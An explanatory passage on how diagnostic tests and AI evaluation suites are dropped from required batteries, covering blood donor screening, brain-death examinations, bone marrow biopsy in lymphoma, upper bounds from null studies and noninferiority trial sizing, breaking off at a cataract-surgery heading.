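# How diagnostic tests and AI evaluations are dropped from standard protocols, and the review rules that govern removal

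## Test batteries and the ways a test leaves them

A test battery is a fixed set of tests that a protocol requires for every case of a given kind. Hospitals run batteries on patients before surgery, screening programmes on newborns, and blood services on donations. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run them on new models and usually call them evaluation suites. Batteries tend to grow because new diseases and worries bring new tests, but they also shrink. Removing a test means deleting it from the required set, making it optional or narrowing the cases in which staff must run it. Medical researchers call stopping ineffective, harmful or unproven practices de-implementation, among other names. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reports 43 terms for it across 109 publications.

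Laboratories in the United States run a battery of tests on each blood donation. According to the CDC's *Clinical Testing Guidance for Blood Safety*, they check for hepatitis B and C, HIV, syphilis, West Nile virus and HTLV, a virus that causes leukaemia or neurological disease in a small share of carriers. Three of the tests are for hepatitis B. One detects the surface antigen (HBsAg), a protein present during active infection. Another detects the donor's antibodies to the core of the virus (anti-HBc), and a nucleic acid test (NAT) detects viral DNA. According to *Infectious Disease Screening*, by Crowder, Steele and Stramer, the battery consisted only of syphilis testing in the 1940s and 1950s, and later additions included tests for HBsAg in the 1970s, HIV antibodies in 1985 and the parasite *Babesia* in 2019.

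An AI developer's evaluation suite has much the same form. Before releasing a model, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do (help with a cyberattack, say), and safety evaluations, which test how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. A published policy, the safety framework, sets out which risks the developer tests for and when. The developer publishes the results in a system card with the model. Each case is a model instead of a unit of blood, and a developer may put only a handful of models through its suite in a year, while blood researchers can pool tens of millions of donations.

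### What a test adds to the others

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. A false positive is a non-case that it flags. *Diagnosing ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAP) in UK NHS ICUs* explains that a test needs high sensitivity to rule a disease out and high specificity to rule one in.

Both figures describe a test on its own, while incremental yield measures what the test adds to a battery. It is the share of cases in which the test finds something that matters and that the rest of the battery would have missed. The invented counts below are for 10,000 donations, 100 of them infected, screened with test A and with the rest of a battery.

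| Result | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| A positive, rest positive | 95 | 9 |
| A positive, rest negative | 0 | 90 |
| A negative, rest positive | 4 | 41 |
| A negative, rest negative | 1 | 9,760 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Test A flags 95 of the 100 infected donations, a sensitivity of 95%, and passes 9,801 of the 9,900 clean ones, a specificity of 99%. It is a good test by most standards, but its incremental yield is 0 in 10,000 because the other tests flag the same 95 infected donations. Removing it would let no additional infected units through and would prevent 90 clean ones from being discarded. A much worse test, with a sensitivity of only 5%, could add more to this battery if one of the five infected units it flagged was the one that every other test missed. Its incremental yield would then be 1 in 10,000.

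The effect of dropping a test also depends on how the battery combines results. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* distinguishes an OR rule, under which one positive test is enough for a positive result, from an AND rule, under which every test must be positive. US blood centres use an OR rule. With some exceptions, *Testing Requirements for Relevant Transfusion-Transmitted Infections*, in the online federal code (eCFR), forbids them to ship a unit that is reactive on any required screening test. Under an OR rule, an extra test can never lower the battery's sensitivity or raise its specificity. Ten independent tests, each with a specificity of 99%, would together flag nearly 10% of clean cases (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Under an AND rule the effects are reversed, so a battery with one test dropped finds more cases but also raises more false alarms.

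Hepatitis B testing closely resembles the invented table. *Hepatitis B Virus Blood Screening* cites a multiregional study of 9,455 donors with confirmed infection. HBsAg was positive in about 91% of them, yet researchers have so far found no confirmed infection in which it was the only positive marker. Dutch figures in *Literature Review of Occult Hepatitis B Infection* show a similar pattern. Among donors with confirmed or probable recent infection, 20 were detected only by anti-HBc, 5 only by NAT on pooled samples, and none only by HBsAg.

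That yield of zero depends on the other tests staying in the battery. Of the 9,455 donors, 6.45%, or about 610 people, tested positive for both HBsAg and anti-HBc but negative on the NAT. Anti-HBc would still detect these donors if a blood service dropped HBsAg, but they would pass screening if it dropped both. Two proposals to remove a test can therefore each be sound on their own evidence but unsafe together, and a figure for incremental yield means little without a list of the other tests in the battery.

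Researchers also disagree about what counts as a find. *Diagnostic Yield and Incremental Value of 16S rRNA Gene PCR and Sequencing* reviews bacterial gene tests on heart valves removed from patients with infected hearts. It counts a find only when the gene test was the sole positive or sole informative method. This excludes results that merely confirmed a culture, although some of the original studies used a broader notion of "diagnostic benefit". The patients had also not all had the same other tests, so even the strict figure does not compare the gene test with the same alternatives in every patient.

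### The jobs a test can do

A yield of zero is decisive only if the test's only purpose is to find cases. Some tests exist to confirm another test's result. Under the federal rules in eCFR, a blood centre that gets a reactive screening result must generally run a supplemental test on the donation. The supplemental test has no yield by the strict definition, since screening has already flagged the unit, but it helps to tell a donor with hepatitis from a donor with a false positive. Similarly, what *Targeted test evaluation* calls a triage test is used to decide which patients go on to have another test. The later test would find every case the triage test finds, but many more people would have to take it if there were no triage test.

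Other tests exist to catch rare failures. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Use of Nucleic Acid Tests on Pooled and Individual Samples from Donations* (2004) listed the remaining sources of HIV and hepatitis C risk in donated blood: donations given before standard tests can detect an infection (the window period), unusual viral variants, donors whose antibodies appear late or never, and laboratory error. Window-period donations are so uncommon that manufacturers needed large-scale studies to show that nucleic acid testing worked as a screen. A test for such rare cases will show no detections in nearly every month's figures.

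A battery's results also form a record that people outside the laboratory come to depend on. In 2016 epidemiologists used results from Puerto Rico's two largest blood centres to estimate how far Zika had spread on the island. *Use of Blood Donor Screening Data to Estimate Zika Virus Incidence* estimates that 469,321 people, or 12.9% of the population, were infected between 3 April and 12 August, assuming that the virus stays detectable in blood for 9.9 days. Clinics alone could not have produced that number, because most people with Zika have no symptoms. *Hepatitis B Blood Donor Screening Data* argues for using Canadian donor results in the same way, including HBsAg results that go back to 1972.

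A test's remaining job is to keep people careful because they know somebody will check. Random drug tests for drivers and athletes work partly this way, and an AI team that expects a test for dangerous knowledge may filter its training data beforehand. This job is the hardest to measure because a test that deters people successfully finds almost nothing, so a study of its yield will make it look useless.

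### Eight routes out

Tests leave batteries by at least eight routes.

- Researchers find that the test adds nothing, which is the argument for dropping HBsAg, as FDA (2025) proposed in draft guidance for blood centres.
- A newer test takes over the work, as NAT did from the HIV p24 antigen test, which FDA declared unnecessary in 2004 for centres using NAT as recommended.
- Scores saturate, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines as losing the power to tell the leading models apart, and a benchmark such as GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, gives way to a harder one.
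- The test turns out to be faulty, as when the CDC's first coronavirus kit misfired in February 2020 and laboratories got permission to leave out one of its three components.
- Cost or delay comes to outweigh the benefit, which was part of the British government's case for ending free coronavirus tests for most people in England in April 2022.
- The owner redefines what the battery is for, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it took persuasion off the list of risks that its safety framework tracks.
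- The protocol narrows the trigger for running the test, as Crowder and colleagues describe for the Chagas parasite: new infections among US residents are so rare that in 2010 FDA endorsed testing each donor once instead of testing every donation.
- Staff quietly stop running it, as happened to the hospital autopsy, which *The evolution of postmortem investigation* puts at 50% of US cases at its height and 7.4% by 2020.

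Removals often combine several of these. In 1986 and 1987 AABB, the professional association for blood banking and transfusion, recommended two stand-in tests, ALT (a liver enzyme) and anti-HBc, for a form of hepatitis whose virus nobody had yet identified. Once blood centres had an antibody test for the virus itself, hepatitis C, both stand-ins had lost their original purpose. AABB dropped its ALT recommendation in 1995. Anti-HBc survived because FDA had required it in 1991 as an additional screen for hepatitis B, and it is now one of the two tests that make HBsAg look redundant. Reviewers who considered only the original purpose of anti-HBc in 1995 would have dropped a useful test.

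Norton and Chambers (2020), in *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions*, sort such changes by action: removing a practice, replacing it, reducing how often staff deliver it, or restricting who receives it. Their scheme covers both treatments and tests, but most of this literature is about treatments. Of the 109 publications that Niven and colleagues reviewed, 68 concerned therapies and 27 concerned diagnostics. Harm was the most common reason given for stopping (80 publications), followed by lack of efficacy (69) and poor value for money (37). Those proportions may not apply to tests, which seldom injure anyone directly. For AI benchmarks, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists different grounds, including saturation, memorised answers, design flaws and a change in the context of use.

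Dropping one test for an infection is a smaller change than ending all testing for it. The proposal on HBsAg is the smaller kind. According to draft guidance quoted by America's Blood Centers, a trade group, FDA considers HBsAg testing unnecessary when a centre tests donations for both HBV DNA and anti-HBc, though the change does not extend to source plasma. Zika was dropped from the battery altogether. FDA determined that the virus was no longer common enough to affect the donor population, withdrew its guidance and let centres stop testing. CDC dates the end of the requirement to May 2021. Under the federal rules in eCFR, centres may stop testing for HTLV, syphilis, West Nile virus and Chagas disease by an FDA-accepted procedure once evidence on the risk of transmission shows that testing is no longer necessary. The rules contain no such provision for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C, for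 which only the choice of tests is open to argument.

### Wrongful removal and wrongful retention

Someone deciding whether to remove a test can make two errors. Wrongful removal is dropping a test that was still detecting problems. Wrongful retention is keeping a test that does more harm than good, through false alarms, delay, or money better spent elsewhere.

HBsAg may well be a case of wrongful retention. According to America's Blood Centers (2025), an FDA advisory committee was to discuss ending the requirement on 2 and 3 April 2020, but FDA postponed the meeting, and the committee left HBsAg out when it did meet. FDA did not issue draft guidance until July 2025. AABB's *REGULATORY UPDATE* (2026) reported in January that FDA planned to issue final hepatitis B guidance that year, but FDA's *Blood Guidances* still listed it as a draft in June 2026. America's Blood Centers estimates that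 the test costs $1.00 to $1.50 each time, or $15 million to $22.5 million a year. It also cites an analysis of 22.4 million donations in which ending the test would add less than one infection per 4 million donations. On those figures, blood centres spend at least $4 million to $6 million for each infection prevented. The group's members pay for the tests and want the requirement gone, so its cost estimate deserves some caution, but even half that cost per infection would be hard to defend.

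All of this can be counted because the testing continues. A laboratory that runs a useless test has invoices for it and a log of its false positives. The Dutch blood service could readmit 350 donors after false anti-HBc results because it had those results on file. When a test is wrongly removed, nobody records what it would have found. Suppose the HBsAg test was still catching an infected unit. After removal, that unit would go to a patient, who might fall ill months later, and a doctor would have to consider the transfusion among many likelier causes to trace the illness to it.

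Fear of blame, by contrast, discourages removal. Norton and Chambers describe clinicians who continue low-value practices because they fear a malpractice suit or have been accused of withholding care. A missed diagnosis, if anyone traces it, can be blamed on a particular person, whereas the cost of an unnecessary test is spread across everybody. So the available data make wrongful removal look rarer than it is, while the people deciding may fear it more than they should, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

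After a test is dropped, the errors it would have caught can go undetected for decades, as happened with the autopsy. In 1971 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, stopped requiring a minimum number of autopsies. Families refused them, doctors did not ask for them, and hospitals worried about expense and lawsuits. Yet *Closing the gap* reports that where pathologists still perform autopsies, in roughly 20% to 30% of cases they find major discrepancies with the diagnosis made in life, a share that has stayed fairly stable despite better scans and laboratory tests. Doctors may be more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them, so the rate among all deaths may be lower, but no one knows by how much because more than nine in ten deaths are not followed by an autopsy.

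## What a small or null study can show about a test

Proposals to remove a test usually rest on studies of records from when the test was still in use, which report that its incremental yield was zero or close to it. A null study finds no difference, or no cases, but it may have been too small to find them. Anyone who relies on such a study needs to know how much the test could still be catching, given the study's results.

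### "No difference found" and "no difference"

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its result is not statistically significant. By convention, a result is non-significant when its P value is above 0.05, meaning that two equally good treatments would produce a difference at least that large more than one time in twenty. A useless treatment will usually give such a result, but so will a good treatment tried on too few patients.

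One of their examples is a trial that compared two emergency treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet, the drug octreotide and an injection that seals the vein. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance even if the difference they considered worthwhile was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

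Mistakes like this can delay good treatments for years. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five reached significance, but together they showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Small trials were not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 non-significant trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Nine years after their first note, Altman and Bland (2004) described another example in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*. A research team had concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections, although its data were compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

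Treating a small study's null result as evidence of no benefit does different harm when the study is of a test already in use. Altman and Bland accept that it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, so an undersized trial of a new drug tends to leave patients with the care they already had. An undersized study of an existing test can be used to argue for changing that care, and the smaller the study, the more likely it is to report that the test found nothing.

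### The rule of three

When a study has seen no events at all, a short calculation gives the upper confidence bound, which is the highest rate still compatible with the data. Suppose that a test makes a unique find in a fraction p of cases. The chance that any one case yields no such find is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all yield none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n blanks would still happen 5% of the time:

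(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this as the "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restated it for surgeons, who were then reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The paper recommends the rule for more than 30 cases, though at 20 it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact 14%. It applies the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The highest rate of these outcomes compatible with the data ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

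If a test catches a case that other tests miss in 1 of every 500 patients, a study of 200 patients has about a 67% chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of including no such case. About two in three studies of that size would report that the test adds nothing. Their upper bound on the rate of such cases would be 3/200, or 1.5%, which is more than seven times the true rate. Researchers would need about 1,500 patients to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

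| Patients studied | Chance of no finds if the true rate is 1 in 500 | Upper bound after no finds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 6% (1 in 17) |
| 200 | 67% | 1.5% (1 in 67) |
| 500 | 37% | 0.6% (1 in 167) |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.3% (1 in 333) |
| 1,500 | 5% | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| 5,000 | under 0.01% | 0.06% (1 in 1,667) |

Even at a rate of 1 in 500, a service that tests 10,000 people a year would miss 20 of them annually without the test. The bound therefore has to be multiplied by the number of people who will go through the protocol.

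Similar rules apply to studies with one or two finds. The upper bound is about 4.7/n after one find and about 6.3/n after two, so a single find in 1,500 patients gives a bound of 0.32% instead of 0.2%. The bound also depends on the type of interval, so two papers can correctly report different bounds from the same data. The rule of three puts the whole 5% of error above the bound, whereas an ordinary two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% there, which raises the bound after zero finds to about 3.7/n.

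All this assumes that the researchers would have noticed an event if one had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on drug harms, suggests checking any report of zero events for how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. Of these, the formula uses only the number of patients.

### The second brain-death examination

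US law treats a person as dead when all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly stopped. Doctors establish this at the bedside by checking for a coma with a known cause and for the absence of brainstem reflexes, such as the pupil's response to light. They then perform the apnoea test, in which they disconnect the ventilator and watch for any attempt to breathe. In New York, a Department of Health panel recommended two clinical examinations six hours apart, which would give a patient who still had some brain function a second chance to show it.

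Dana Lustbader and colleagues, in *Second brain death examination may negatively affect organ donation* (2011), reviewed 1,229 adults and 82 children whom doctors at 100 New York hospitals had pronounced brain dead between June 2007 and December 2009. None had regained brainstem function by the second examination. It came 19.2 hours after the first on average, about three times the recommended gap. As the gap lengthened, families' consent to organ donation fell from 57% to 45%, and 166 patients had a cardiac arrest between the examinations or after the second. HealthDay quoted Lustbader as saying that the second examination "does not add anything", and she and her colleagues concluded that one examination was enough for patients over a year old.

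Zero cases in 1,311 patients gives an upper bound of 0.23%, or about 1 in 437. This is much tighter than most removal studies achieve, but it is weak reassurance when the error is declaring a living person dead. Based on the count alone, another series of the same size could contain three such errors.

How patients entered the sample is a bigger concern than how many there were. The abstract describes people "pronounced brain dead". In a hospital that followed the two-examination rule, a patient who showed a reflex at the second examination would not have been pronounced dead, and so might never have appeared in the records. If every patient entered the sample this way, the study had to find zero errors, however many the second examination was catching. The selection was probably looser, because some of the cardiac arrests apparently came between the two examinations, so those patients must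 have entered the data after only one. Still, a sound count would start with everyone who met the criteria at the first examination and follow them all, including any later found to have brain function.

Patients whose hearts stopped before the second examination could not have had one, so they also come out of the denominator. Even if all 166 arrests had come that early, 1,145 patients would remain and the bound would rise only to 0.26%.

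The American Academy of Neurology had moved to a single examination before these figures appeared. Wijdicks, Varelas and colleagues (2010) advised in *Evidence-based guideline update*, the Academy's guideline for adults, that one examination should suffice if enough time had passed since the injury to exclude recovery. They marked this advice as not evidence-based because they had found no detailed studies of repeat examinations in adults. They also found no peer-reviewed report of an adult who recovered brain function after a diagnosis that met the Academy's 1995 criteria. Nine papers described conditions that imitate brain death, such as a severe form of Guillain-Barré syndrome or an overdose of the muscle relaxant baclofen, but doctors had not carried out a complete examination on any of those patients.

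New York followed in November 2011, when the State Department of Health's *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death* dropped the second assessment of brainstem reflexes and moved the waiting period to before the first. Doctors now had to rule out recovery, usually by waiting several hours, before starting the examination. The second assessment had both repeated the observation and enforced a delay, and New York kept the delay. That was a sensible way to remove a test, but the state justified it less carefully. It claimed that the evidence showed several disadvantages and "no concomitant benefits" to the second assessment. A null result with an upper bound of 1 in 437 cannot show that there was no benefit.

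A later, much smaller study supports the same conclusion. *One comprehensive clinical neurologic examination is sufficient to declare brain death* (Varelas, 2021) combined 12 years of records from one tertiary hospital and an organ procurement organisation. Doctors had declared 122 patients dead after one examination and 144 after two, and nobody in either group regained brain function. With only 144 patients examined twice, the true rate at which a second examination would find recovered function could be as high as 2.1%. Consent to donation was almost identical in the two groups, at 73% and 72%, whereas in New York it fell as the delay grew. Perhaps families' reluctance caused some of the long delays in New York, rather than resulting from them. Varelas limited the conclusion to patients whose brain injury did not come from lack of oxygen.

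The American Academy of Neurology (2023) and three other medical societies issued a joint guideline on brain death in adults and children, using a consensus process because high-quality evidence was still lacking. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the guideline requires one examination in adults and gives that recommendation its highest grade, Level A. Its recommendation on a second examination in adults was the only one with the lowest grade, Level C, for steps that clinicians "may" take. *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* (Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) still bases its teaching on this guideline.

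For children, the 2023 guideline requires two examinations and two apnoea tests, 12 hours apart, contrary to the conclusion of Lustbader and colleagues. The New York sample was too small to settle the question, because zero events in 82 children gives an upper bound of 3.7%, or 1 in 27, on the rate. There were also known counterexamples. *Neonatal and Pediatric Organ Donation* mentions several reports of children, all victims of cold-water drowning, who regained normal neurological function after an examination consistent with brain death. *Quality improvement in the determination of death by neurologic criteria* explains that infants' brainstems may withstand a lack of oxygen better than those of older patients, so infants may need particular care after a cardiac arrest.

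Other countries have found different compromises. *Brain death*, a clinical overview, gives the usual number of examinations as one to three. Brazil kept two but shortened the interval between them, according to *Diagnosis of brain death in Brazil*. The shorter interval reduces the delay, which caused most of the measurable harm in New York.

### Bone marrow biopsy in Hodgkin lymphoma

Hodgkin lymphoma is a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors stage it from I to IV by how far it has spread, and disease in the bone marrow means stage IV. They traditionally checked the marrow by removing a core of it with a needle, usually from the hip bone, a painful procedure. A PET-CT scan can examine the whole skeleton at once by showing where tissue takes up unusual amounts of a radioactive sugar.

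In *Routine Bone Marrow Biopsy Has Little or No Therapeutic Consequence* (2012), Tarec Christoffer El-Galaly and colleagues looked back at 454 newly diagnosed patients who had undergone both a scan and a bone marrow biopsy. They worked out each patient's stage, risk group and treatment plan with and without the biopsy result. Leaving out the biopsy would not have changed any patient's risk assessment or treatment. HealthDay reports that 18% of the patients had focal bone lesions on the scan and 6% had a positive biopsy.

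The biopsy did detect some disease that the scan missed. The scan showed focal lesions in 85% of the roughly 27 patients with positive biopsies, so about four had none. Counting these four as additional findings gives the biopsy an incremental yield of nearly 1%. But no patient whom the scan placed in stage I or II had a positive biopsy, so these four were already known to have advanced disease, and the biopsy result did not change their treatment.

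With treatment change as the outcome, zero in 454 gives an upper bound of 0.66%, or about 1 patient in 151. A biopsy that changed treatment in 1 patient in 500 would have had a 40% chance of changing no one's treatment in this study. Applying the same bound to early-stage patients, in whom an unexpected positive biopsy would matter most, would overstate the case for removal because they were only part of the sample. If they made up half of it, for example, the bound for them would be about 1.3%.

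The scan was to replace the biopsy, but only 28% of the patients with focal lesions on the scan had a positive biopsy. In the rest, the lesions may have been false alarms, or the needle may have missed real disease, since a biopsy samples one small piece of bone. Comparing the two tests cannot show which explanation is right, because the comparison assumes the biopsy is correct, and its accuracy is in question. If many of the lesions were false alarms, doctors who rely on the scan alone could place some patients in too high a stage and overtreat them.

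An article on CancerNetwork said sensitive scans would probably replace the marrow biopsy in Hodgkin lymphoma, but argued that doctors first needed internationally accepted criteria for a positive scan, validated in community practice. In 2014 the Lugano classification, an international system for staging lymphoma, stopped requiring the biopsy for Hodgkin patients who had a PET-CT scan.

The evidence was thinner in diffuse large B-cell lymphoma (DLBCL), a more common cancer. *Bone marrow biopsy in diffuse large B-cell lymphoma* (Adams, de Klerk and colleagues, 2015) found that the biopsy changed treatment in none of 113 patients, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 4.0%. Adams and colleagues took this as support for omitting the biopsy from routine staging. But their data could not rule out that it changes treatment for 1 patient in 25, and a test that did so would be well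 worth keeping for many cancers. The Lugano recommendations still allowed a biopsy in DLBCL when the scan was negative and the result would affect care.

### Problems that a larger sample does not solve

The upper bound accounts only for chance. A study of thousands of patients can still be wrong because of who was in it, who did the testing or what the researchers counted.

Retrospective selection is the most common problem, since most removal studies use old records. El-Galaly and colleagues could include only patients who had both the scan and the biopsy. If doctors had been skipping the biopsy in patients who were frail or seemed certain to have early disease, the results would provide little evidence about these groups. In the brain-death study, patients might have entered the records only after the second examination had confirmed the first. A reviewer can check for both problems by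 asking when patients joined the sample and whether the disputed test's result could have affected their inclusion.

A study can also choose the wrong controls. The guideline by Wijdicks and colleagues describes a study in which CT angiography, a scan of the brain's blood vessels, showed no flow in 14 brain-dead patients and normal flow in every healthy control. Doctors can already tell these two groups apart without a scan. The difficult cases are comatose patients who have lost most brainstem reflexes but are not brain dead, and the study included none. Another scan, magnetic resonance angiography, was tested on comatose patients, but only 10 of them. It produced no false positives, but the guideline noted that this result was consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 27.8%. The guideline therefore did not endorse the new scans. It applied this upper-bound reasoning strictly to new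 tests but relied on expert opinion when deciding whether to drop an old one.

A comparison of two tests can also mislead if the people interpreting one knew the result of the other. A radiologist who has seen a positive marrow biopsy may look harder at the hip bone on the scan and report a faint lesion. The scan then seems to find everything the biopsy found, so the biopsy looks redundant even though the radiologist relied on it to spot the lesion. Researchers can prevent this by having someone read the scans again without access to the biopsy results.

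Studies at expert centres may also understate the value of a second examination. A specialist who declares brain death every week may leave nothing for a second examiner to find, while a doctor who does it once a year may overlook a sedative still in the patient's blood. Wijdicks and colleagues report common deficiencies in the documentation of brain-death diagnoses and differences in procedure even among leading US hospitals. The patients in their nine papers on imitators of brain death had never had a complete examination, so the realistic danger is a poor first examination. A study of good first examinations cannot measure how often a second would correct a poor one. In this respect, New York's 100 hospitals are better evidence than the single tertiary hospital in Varelas. The state also told hospitals to set standards for training doctors and assessing their competence before allowing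 them to make the diagnosis, which addresses the problem more directly than a second examination by an equally inexperienced colleague.

Many removal studies use a surrogate outcome, which is easier to measure than the patient's eventual health. A change in the treatment plan is a reasonable surrogate for a staging test because a result that alters no decision can hardly alter survival. But whether a result changes the plan depends on the treatments available. In the DLBCL series, the biopsy moved a few patients into a higher risk group, which made no difference only because doctors gave both groups the same treatment. Adams and colleagues therefore limited their conclusion to "the current risk stratification and treatment era". If a new drug became available for high-risk patients alone, the same biopsy results would change treatment, and the null study would no longer apply.

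Studies with a comparison group can also be weakened when people assigned to go without the test get it anyway, as happened in the PLCO trial of prostate cancer screening. Suppose that dropping a test would cause one extra missed case per 500 patients, but half of those assigned to go without it have it done elsewhere. The difference between the groups would shrink to one per 1,000. Because the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, the trial would need about four times as many patients. If the investigators do not enlarge it, they are likely to report no difference, and readers may conclude that the test is useless even though half of the comparison group had it.

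The upper bound for a subgroup has to be calculated from the subgroup's own size. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to groups defined by age or sex as well as to whole samples. A study of 1,500 patients with no finds has an upper bound of 0.2% overall, but if 60 of them were pregnant, the bound for pregnant patients is 5%. Researchers seldom report subgroup bounds, but readers can calculate them from the table of patient characteristics. If a subgroup is small and has a biological reason to differ, as with infants' brainstems, the test can be kept for that subgroup and removed for everyone else.

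### When zero events are enough

A null result can still be useful. Martin Burton, writing for the evidence-review organisation Cochrane, points out that reviewers with a large body of data and no detectable difference often conclude that a treatment does not work. They mean that any remaining effect would be too small to matter and that more studies would be a waste. The same reasoning applies to a test if someone has specified what rate of missed cases would be too small to matter. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the number of blank cases required, which is 3,000 for a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3 million for 1 in a million. Noninferiority trials set this kind of limit in advance.

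Researchers studying a test for a rare condition can use a much smaller sample if they include only people who have the disease. If none of the 9,455 blood donors with confirmed hepatitis B was positive on HBsAg alone, the upper bound for such cases is about 1 in 3,150 infected donors. If 1 donor in 10,000 were infected, HBsAg would be the only test to detect an infection in at most about 1 donation in 31 million. Researchers would need almost 95 million ordinary donations to establish the same limit. But if the infections were confirmed by requiring a positive result on one of the other two tests, donors positive only on HBsAg would have been excluded from the sample, and the zero would be as uninformative as one from a register of patients who had already passed a second brain-death examination.

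A null result can also be stronger evidence when it covers more of the population. *Missing data as data* observes that zero reports from 99% of a population are better evidence of absence than zero reports from 10%, because few people remain who could be exceptions. A national registry of every patient who had a test would come close to the 99% case. However, a decision to remove the test affects next year's patients, so even a complete registry is only a sample of the patients the protocol will cover.

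*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can mislead when people use them in later calculations about decisions. The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the study. For the 1,311 New York patients, if every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the average estimate after seeing zero events is 1 in 1,313, or 0.08%, about a third of the 0.23% upper bound. A prior that also reflected the lack of any published recovery in a properly examined adult would lower the estimate further. Someone who used 0.23% as the expected rate in a cost-benefit calculation would overstate the value of the second examination and might wrongly retain it despite the delays it caused.

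People who want a test removed usually already believe that it finds nothing, and they may build that belief into the prior. To guard against this, a review panel can ask for the prior and its supporting evidence in writing before the analysis, and for the upper bound calculated without the prior. If the results with and without the prior lead to different decisions, the case for removal depends on the prior, and the panel should examine the evidence for it as closely as the study itself.

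## Studies designed to show that a test can be dropped

If every patient had a test, their records can show what it found but not how they would have fared without it. Researchers have to plan a study to learn that. In hospitals this is usually a noninferiority trial, in which some patients go without the test and investigators compare their outcomes with those of patients who had it. Drug regulators faced the same question about a two-year cancer study in rats, but had only a few dozen cases. They collected written predictions of what each rat study would add, then waited for the results.

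### The noninferiority trial step by step

The investigators randomly assign patients to have the test or go without it. This removes the selection bias found in old records, because having the test no longer depends on how ill a patient looked or what an earlier examination found.

Before anyone enrols, investigators set the noninferiority margin, which is the largest worsening of outcomes they would accept in return for dropping the test. A margin chosen after the results are in can always be made wide enough to show noninferiority, so a reviewer should check the protocol or a public trial registry to see when it was set.

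A trial of dropping a test should measure what happens to patients, such as relapses, complications or deaths. Counting diagnoses would nearly always favour the test, because people who go without it receive fewer diagnoses.

A noninferiority trial needs more careful analysis than a trial meant to show a difference, because sloppy work can produce the result the investigators hope for. Patients who ignore their assignment and events that nobody records both tend to make the groups look alike. Investigators should therefore analyse the results in two ways, and a convincing result must hold in both. The intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned. This keeps the groups comparable, but if many patients in the no-test group had the test anyway, the analysis is partly comparing tested patients with other tested patients. The per-protocol analysis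 avoids this problem by counting only patients who followed their assignment, but the patients it leaves out may be sicker or more anxious than the rest, so the groups may no longer be comparable.

Finally, the investigators calculate a confidence interval for the difference in outcomes and check whether its unfavourable end stays within the margin. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point. If patients without the test had 0.2 points more complications, with an interval from 0.4 fewer to 0.8 more, the trial has shown noninferiority. If they had 0.5 points more, with an interval from 0.1 fewer to 1.1 more, it has not, even though the difference is not statistically significant. A very large trial might find 0.6 points more, with an interval from 0.3 to 0.9. The untested patients almost certainly did worse, but the result still counts as noninferior because the investigators had agreed in advance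 to accept an increase of up to 1 point.

### How many patients a trial needs

For an outcome that each patient either has or does not have, the usual formula is:

n per arm = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the share of patients expected to have the bad outcome, assumed to be the same in both arms. z_α is set by the accepted risk of passing a removal whose true harm is as large as the margin. z_β is set by the power, the chance of showing noninferiority if dropping the test makes no difference. With n patients in each arm, the difference in observed rates has variance 2p(1 − p)/n, so the formula gives the n at which the margin equals z_α + z_β standard errors.

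With a complication rate of 3%, a margin of 1 percentage point, a one-sided error of 2.5% (z_α = 1.96) and a power of 90% (z_β = 1.28), the trial needs about 6,100 patients per arm, or 12,200 in all. The number per arm is (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01², or about 10.5 × 0.0582 / 0.0001.

| Margin | Patients per arm | Extra complications the margin allows per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
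| 2 points | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 6,100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 points | 24,500 | 500 |
| 0.1 points | 612,000 | 100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, which gives investigators with a limited budget a reason to choose a wide margin. The formula can also underestimate the sample size, because it assumes that removing the test is harmless. If removal caused 0.3 points more complications, the trial would need about 12,500 patients per arm to keep its power, since only 0.7 points of the 1-point margin would be left.

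### Routine tests before cataract surgery

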